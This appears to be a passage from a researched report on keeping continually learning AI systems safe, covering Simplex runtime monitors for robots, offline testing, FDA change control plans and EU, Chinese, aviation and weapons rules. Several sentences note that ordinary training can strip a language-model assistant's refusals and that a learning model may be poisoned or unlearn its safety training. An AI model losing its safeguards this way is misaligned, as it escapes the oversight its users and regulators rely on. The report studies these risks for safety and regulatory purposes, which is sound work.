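For machines that move, engineers can restrict what the learner controls. The classic design is *Simplex*, first developed for safely trying out new controllers and updating running systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an untrusted, high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller on standby, and a monitor that determines when to switch. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the learner's authority, not to make the learner fully verifiable. An auditor can then concentrate on the monitor and the safe controller, which don't need to change.

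The monitor has to act before the machine is in danger. In the system that Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, tested on a four-legged robot, the learner has control only in an inner part of the safe zone. If the robot is safe while its distance $s$ from a path is less than $c$, the learner must stay within

$$|s| < \eta c, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1$$

Suppose $c$ is 10 cm and $\eta$ is 0.7, so the monitor switches controllers at 7 cm. If the robot is drifting at 20 cm per second and the safe controller needs a tenth of a second to take effect, the robot reaches 9 cm before it starts to come back. Once it is back in the inner zone, the learner regains control. The learner also trains on what the safe controller did, so the safe controller may have to take over less often over time.

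In an earlier experiment, *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) compared three controllers on a real four-legged robot. One was trained in simulation and then frozen, one kept learning for 20 episodes without a fallback, and one learned with a fallback. The third kept the robot safe in every episode shown, including its first. The paper concludes that the robot needed to keep learning in the real world, but that learning without the fallback didn't guarantee its safety.

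The learner gets more freedom when the safe controller can be proven to recover from more states. If engineers can prove that the controller recovers from 5 cm but can't prove it for 7 cm, the monitor must switch at or before 5 cm, even if the controller would have recovered from 7 cm. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) ease this restriction for mobile robots by providing several safe controllers and working out during operation which states each can recover from. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

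Such guarantees depend on the accuracy of the physics model behind them. Mao and colleagues warn that a fallback designed for normal ground may fail in conditions its model leaves out, and give freezing rain as an example of an unpredictable environment. Their own safe controller includes a "real-time patch" to handle unexpected conditions, which an auditor would also need to check.

Adams could have switched off the X-15's adaptive system, but that fallback relied on a pilot in trouble remembering to use it. An automatic monitor doesn't rely on the pilot's memory. It works best where sensors can measure danger directly, as with position or speed. Nobody knows how to write a simple, verified controller that takes over when a chatbot becomes dishonest. A wake-word detector could fall back on its original frozen model, but it would first have to detect that its new model was wrong.

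### Testing a device that is offline

When a device is offline, its owner or the device itself may have to run the tests. A full freeze, a timed reset, fixed limits on the weights and a Simplex monitor all work without a connection. Testing a candidate update is harder because the device needs fresh examples with known answers.

Pavan and colleagues describe several ways a device can get answers to learn from. The user may label a few examples, a second sensor may supply the answers, or the device may prompt the user to perform movements in a set order. A designer could keep some of these answers back for testing. For example, a pressure sensor that gets ten reference measurements a month could learn from eight and be tested on the other two. But two measurements are weak evidence, and if the reference instrument is faulty, the sensor will learn the wrong correction and still pass the test.

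Xie advises that when the person teaching the model may be dishonest, the test data should come from someone else. For an offline device, this probably means either tests that the manufacturer installed before sale, which cover only the old conditions, or a visit from a technician. Until the visit, the device could save its candidate model and keep using the tested one, though a crop sensor with yearly visits would then improve only once a year.

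A manufacturer could also limit how many updates a device can make between outside tests. For instance, a device might return to its original weights after 1,000 updates without a test. This would stop a device that nobody tests from drifting for years, but the updates made before the reset could still be unsafe.

### The case against freezing

A frozen model can become dangerous without changing at all. Behdin and colleagues argue that this makes freezing the wrong default for systems that learn from rewards and still receive a reliable reward signal after deployment. They list four reasons why conditions change:

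- The system's own actions change its surroundings. When a ride-hailing company sends a driver across town, fewer drivers are left for the next customer nearby.
- The surroundings change by themselves, as machines wear out and seasons pass.
- People change what they want from the system, perhaps because of a new safety rule.
- Situations arise that nobody included in the training.

They also argue that the real world is too complex for any finite model to handle perfectly. No fixed set of weights will be best for every situation, so a system that keeps learning from its rewards can do better than one that stops. Periodic retraining helps, but performance declines between releases until somebody notices. They accept that engineers can test a fixed system exhaustively before release, but argue that it will then either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, which has its own risks. A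 system that keeps learning might also adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch.

Two commercial systems improved by learning from use after deployment. In 2021 Lyft began matching drivers to riders with a method that kept learning from the results. The method brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened pickup times. After training on users' reactions, Cursor's Tab made 21% fewer code suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

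These are real gains in usefulness, but neither revenue nor accepted suggestions would reveal a rare dangerous failure. Both companies controlled the learning centrally, and Lyft first ran long experiments that alternated between matching methods. The two cases are therefore good evidence for learning under close supervision, but little evidence about a million devices that each learn alone.

The argument refutes the idea that a frozen model stays safe forever, but it is much weaker against the usual practice of freezing a model and regularly replacing it with a newly tested one. Behdin and colleagues accept retraining as a legitimate way to adapt, and object mainly that people rather than the system decide when and how it happens. That decision is useful to an auditor because it provides an opportunity to test the model. Their advice to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned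 artifacts" would leave an audit with no fixed version to refer to. The advice also seems unnecessary, since Cursor updates its models within hours and still releases distinct versions.

The case for on-device learning also depends on feedback that many small devices lack. Pavan and colleagues found that a shortage of labelled data often keeps learning methods from working outside the laboratory, and models that adapt without labels often end up worse than frozen ones. New regulations are also a poor reason for learning on the device, because they don't show up in a sensor's readings and somebody has to send an update.

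The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Behdin and colleagues want developers to test learning systems continuously and keep fallback policies ready, which is roughly what the robot experiments did. A walking robot gets immediate feedback, encounters ground that no simulation matched, and can switch to a simpler controller, so letting it learn is probably safer than freezing it. A personal assistant based on a language model has no such controller, and harmless training can remove its refusals. Its maker would do better to freeze the weights and store what the assistant learns about its owner in notes. Notes can also weaken refusals, but they are easier to inspect and undo.

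## What regulators and standards bodies require of systems that keep learning

Regulation can restrict whether a device learns after sale. Regulators approve or review many products before anyone may use them, and they differ on what happens when a product then changes. The table compares six sets of rules, which differ in legal force. The medical-device laws apply now, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028, and most aviation documents on machine learning are guidance.

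| Rules | May the system learn in use? | Which changes need fresh approval? | What must someone record? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Yes, within an authorised plan | Significant changes outside the plan | Each change and its test results | The regulator first, then the manufacturer |
| Chinese medical devices | No | A new algorithm, or a significant change in performance | Minor changes too, in the manufacturer's quality system | The regulator for major changes, the manufacturer for minor ones |
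| EU medical devices | No explicit rule | Significant changes | Performance after sale | Usually an outside assessor |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, or a new purpose | Events during operation | An outside assessor or the provider |
| Civil aviation | Current guidance covers only frozen models | Changes to the approved design | The approved design and its changes | The aviation authority |
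| Weapons | No explicit treaty rule | Not specified in the treaty | No treaty rule | The state that acquires the weapon |

### How the FDA came to accept planned changes

In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it might call the same heart trace normal on Monday and abnormal on Friday. The AI software the FDA had cleared by then was typically locked. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer needed a new review for any change that significantly affected performance, so a device that learns daily might need a new review every day.

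An analogue chip running a frozen model might not count as "locked" under the FDA's definition, because conductance drift can change the chip's outputs even if nobody has retrained the model.

The FDA proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in advance and have them approved along with the original product. It warned that this might require new legal powers, which Congress granted in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA explained how to write such a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. That version keeps the same three parts and, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, still covers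 automatic updates and adaptation to individual patients.

The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. But if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### What goes into a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software for an intensive-care monitor reads a patient's ECG, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

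The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes. Here the change is retraining on more data to reduce false alarms, with a limit on how much sensitivity the monitor may lose. The manufacturer must also state whether people or software will make the change, whether every unit will get the same one, and how often updates will occur. The FDA accepts answers ranging from yearly updates to continuous adaptation, and from one global version to separate changes for each hospital or patient. For automatic updates, it suggests limiting what the software may change.

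The second part, the modification protocol, covers data collection, retraining, testing and the release of updates. The test data must stay separate from the training data. The manufacturer compares the modified device with both the original and the latest version, which guards against the gradual decline that medical researchers call biocreep. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't install the change.

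In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of unstable patients and may lose no more than 3 points. If the retrained model also scores 90% on $n$ real episodes, the manufacturer still has to show that its true sensitivity is unlikely to be below 87%. With 95% confidence, and treating the original 90% as exact, that requires

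$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}} \le 0.03$$

which gives about 271 episodes. A group of hospitals could collect that many.

If the new model passes, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and installs it without another review. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new submission before claiming this ability, because the plan included neither the new use nor a way to test it. A planned change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer makes it using a method that isn't in the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, this happens when the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to establish the right answers differently from how the plan said it would.

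Under these limits, a plan allows much less than unrestricted learning. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise states that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues that identified 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way to notify users and an impact assessment.

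One example is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that Fibresolve's manufacturer made under a plan. The updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and its subgroup results had to be no worse than the previous version's. Fibresolve's model is locked, so it does not learn in use. The manufacturer retrained it centrally and tested the result before release.

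According to *AEGIS* (2026), the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and marketed devices are generally locked. There seems to be no public example of an authorised device whose model retrains itself separately on each unit, so the FDA's willingness to consider such devices is largely untested.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published its own guidance on change plans for software to bring national rules closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

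### China's ban on learning in use

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) doesn't allow a medical device to learn while doctors or patients are using it, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The algorithm must be locked and give identical results for identical inputs. Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

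A Chinese manufacturer can still retrain a model and release a new version. The NMPA normally treats a change to the algorithm as major and reviews it. If the manufacturer only adds training data, the change is major when performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. The manufacturer handles smaller changes through its own quality system.

Comparing each release with the last registered version, instead of the last minor update, also guards against biocreep, the accumulation of small losses over successive updates. But statistical significance depends on the size of the test. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. With a separate set of 200 test cases for each version, the difference is about 0.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the change looks minor. With 2,000 cases per version, it is about 3 standard errors, and the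 same change is major. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a review by running a small test, unless the regulator requires a large enough one.

### The European Union

European law on medical devices is less specific. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in the Medical Device Regulation for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn after sale. A significant change to the algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this usually involves an outside assessor called a notified body.

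*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. A proposed reform would introduce change plans similar to the American ones. These would help with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, but manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee what will change.

The EU AI Act directly addresses continued learning. It is already law, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

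Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, a change is not a substantial modification under Article 43(4) if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Annex IV requires the documentation to explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

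A provider can therefore have a learning process assessed, and not only one set of weights. Article 43(4) does not specify how precisely the provider must describe future changes, so much depends on how strict the assessors are. "Accuracy will stay above 90% for every user" is a limit that somebody could check, whereas "The model will adapt to its user" would cover almost anything the model might do.

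Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later. A recruitment tool might rank applicants and then learn from the careers of those who were hired. It would have no data on how the applicants it ranked low would have done, so an early mistake could persist. Developers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and have measures to address any loops that remain.

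Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs need not contain the model's weights, so a dated list of alarms may satisfy Article 12 even though an auditor couldn't use it to rebuild the model that raised them. Six months is also short for a model that changes slowly. If nobody notices until September that a fault began in January, the January entries may be gone.

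An outside organization, called a notified body, assesses most medical devices, but for most systems that are high-risk because of their use, the provider does the assessment itself.

### Aircraft and weapons

Aviation authorities require approval for changes to a certified aircraft design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has limited its machine learning guidance to models that developers train and freeze by the time of approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes in operation, from "learning" AI, which does. SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, have drafted a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models trained offline.

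Although none of these documents legally prohibits learning in flight, an applicant seeking approval for it would have no agreed method for showing that it was safe. An aircraft maker can avoid this problem by recording data in flight, retraining the model on the ground and submitting the new version for approval.

The main international rule on weapons, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, was adopted in 1977. It requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Each state conducts its own review, and no outside body checks the result. The article doesn't mention weapons that change after review, but the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if a modification alters how it functions.

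A weapon that learned in the field could change in this way without anyone deciding to modify it. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that revised its own targeting during a conflict would probably fall under this ban, though the ban wouldn't prohibit learning itself. In 2019 countries in UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed on non-binding guiding principles that repeat the duty of legal review.

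The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its own policy is more specific about learning. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon system to go through testing and evaluation again if machine learning changes how it operates. This is one of the few official rules under which learning itself triggers retesting, but it doesn't specify how large the change has to be.

### A heart monitor that learns every night

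A wristband could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and adjust its model's weights every night using its owner's readings. Whether US medical device rules apply to it depends first on what the manufacturer claims it can do. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle isn't a medical device under US law, so a fitness band could learn every night without the FDA's involvement. If the manufacturer says the band detects atrial fibrillation, the device rules apply.

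China wouldn't allow the nightly learning. The FDA would consider it if an authorised plan covered automatic, daily changes that differ from owner to owner. From August 2028, the EU AI Act would allow changes that the manufacturer had determined in advance, but European device law has no explicit route for them until the reform passes. If the band learned to predict atrial fibrillation a day ahead, the manufacturer couldn't advertise this in the United States under a plan that covered only detection.

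The rules leave testing unresolved. The FDA wants a modified device compared with both the original and the latest version, using independent data with known correct answers. If this applied to every unit, with the same limit as for the hospital monitor, each test would need about 271 real episodes of atrial fibrillation. An owner who had one episode a week would take more than five years to provide that many, and the band would have changed about 1,900 times by then.

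The manufacturer could instead test the learning method before sale by running it on recordings from thousands of patients and counting how many of the resulting models became unsafe. This seems the most practical approach, but it would show only what share of the bands were likely to fail, not which ones. It is unclear from the FDA's guidance whether this would be enough. The agency advises manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with it before applying.

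The band could also store recordings from other people and test itself on them every night. These tests would show whether it still recognised ordinary cases, but reusing them creates a statistical problem. If an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, and the band proposes one every night, the chance that at least one gets through within two weeks is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$$

assuming that the results are independent. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data, but it wrote the question with a manufacturer's releases in mind, and a fleet of bands would run millions of tests.

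Labels and version numbers are also awkward for devices that keep learning. The FDA says the label should reflect the current version and its performance. A device that carries a unique identifier needs a new one for each new version, and a million bands that update nightly would produce 365 million sets of weights a year. It would be more sensible to identify the learning program and its limits and have each band store its own update history, but the guidance doesn't address this.

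The EU's rule on feedback loops, Article 15(4), clearly applies. If the owner dismisses correct alarms because they feel fine, and the band learns to treat those readings as normal, it will raise fewer alarms, giving the owner and their doctor fewer chances to correct it. The rule would require the manufacturer to deal with this, perhaps by having the band ignore dismissals that no doctor has confirmed.

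If the band missed a serious episode, investigators would want the weights it was using that night. American quality rules have required manufacturers to keep records of a device's design, changes to the design and their approval for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. In February 2026, a revised rule based on the international standard ISO 13485 replaced those rules, with requirements that the FDA calls substantially similar. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act explicitly requires each unit to save every night's weights, so investigators might have the plan, the test results and a list of alarms but no copy of the model the band was using.

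A slow decline might never lead to an investigation. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, because such degradation isn't a reportable event. The FDA does expect manufacturers to monitor devices they change under a plan, and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The wristband's manufacturer would have to detect a problem in one person's device, possibly without any data leaving it.

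### Proposals for systems and for revalidation

Several proposals from 2026 would shift attention from the model to the whole system. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules based on testing a model before release work less well when abilities come from sources other than the model, such as extra computing time, added tools or restricted data. It proposes keeping model testing and adding rules for complete systems, the companies that supply them, AI agents and cloud services.

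The proposal lists continual learning as one of three future problems. A safe model might become unsafe because someone poisons its data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training, and the proposal suggests monitoring after release as a possible remedy. Monitoring is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's servers but harder to carry out on a device that works offline. The proposal discusses continual learning only briefly and acknowledges that much will depend on how developers implement it.

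For the wristband, a system-level rule would cover the sensor, the learning rule, the alarm and the information the doctor sees. The FDA already does some of this by asking manufacturers to assess how a change to the model affects the rest of the device.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots. It ties every safety claim to a particular system, task, environment and body of evidence, and argues against presuming that the evidence still holds after a material change, which can be in hardware, software, calibration, human behaviour or the scope of the task. The survey proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, where no claim has been substantiated, to T5, where a system remains trustworthy under controlled change. The levels are meant for comparing systems and planning research, not for certification.

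The principle is sound, but applying it to a learning device requires a measurable definition of "material". If any change to the weights counted, the wristband would need a new assessment every morning. A threshold based on the distance between weights would be easy to compute but a poor guide to behaviour. Better triggers would be a fall in accuracy on stored recordings, a new sensor, a new group of users or a fixed number of updates. These would still miss a fault that the recordings don't cover.

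Kashif and colleagues propose hardware-dependent rules that would group systems by whether their weights are static, keep changing as the system learns, or exist as analogue states, and would adjust the risk assessment for each group. They also suggest building secure audit logs into chips, which could preserve the records that investigators would lack in the wristband case.

Their criticism of existing law is less reliable. They argue that current frameworks assume static weights, but the AI Act has provisions for systems that continue to learn, and the FDA's guidance explicitly covers continuous learning. They cite Article 13 of the AI Act for the duty to keep technical documentation, but that duty is in Article 11. Two of the three laws they list as binding were also defunct when their paper appeared in 2026. President Trump had revoked the US executive order in January 2025, and the Canadian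 bill had lapsed the same month.

Their objection to using computing power as a measure of risk is stronger. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, far more than any wristband would use. But the wristband's medical use can still bring it under the high-risk rules, however little computing it needs.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act's rules on continued learning distinguish between weights that an auditor can copy exactly and weights that nobody can. Sorting devices by hardware would fill that gap. A manufacturer could restore last week's model on a digital wristband and test it. If the wristband were analogue, the manufacturer might have no exact copy to restore, and a plan that relied on rollback would need a different safeguard.
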